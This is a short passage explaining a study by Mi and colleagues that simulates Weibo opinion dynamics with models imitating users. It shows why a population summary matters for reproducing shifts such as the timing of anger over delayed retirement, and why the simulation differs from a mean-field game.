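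Predicting individual responses well was not enough to reproduce the population. In a separate test, a model trained on real responses but without the summary assigned those responses a higher probability than the full system did, yet its divergence was more than 50% greater. It treated each response as independent and did not capture how opinions shifted as people reacted to one another. In a debate about delaying retirement, the full system placed the peak of public anger within three steps of the real one, while this model placed it more than 20 steps too late.

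The models in the simulation imitate what people did, whether or not it was in their interest. Unlike a mean-field game, the simulation has no rewards or best responses, so there is no equilibrium to compute or exploitability to measure. Mi and colleagues keep the idea that a population can influence its members through a summary, but they do not assume that the members are rational. A close match with the Weibo data is therefore not evidence that the users were playing an equilibrium.
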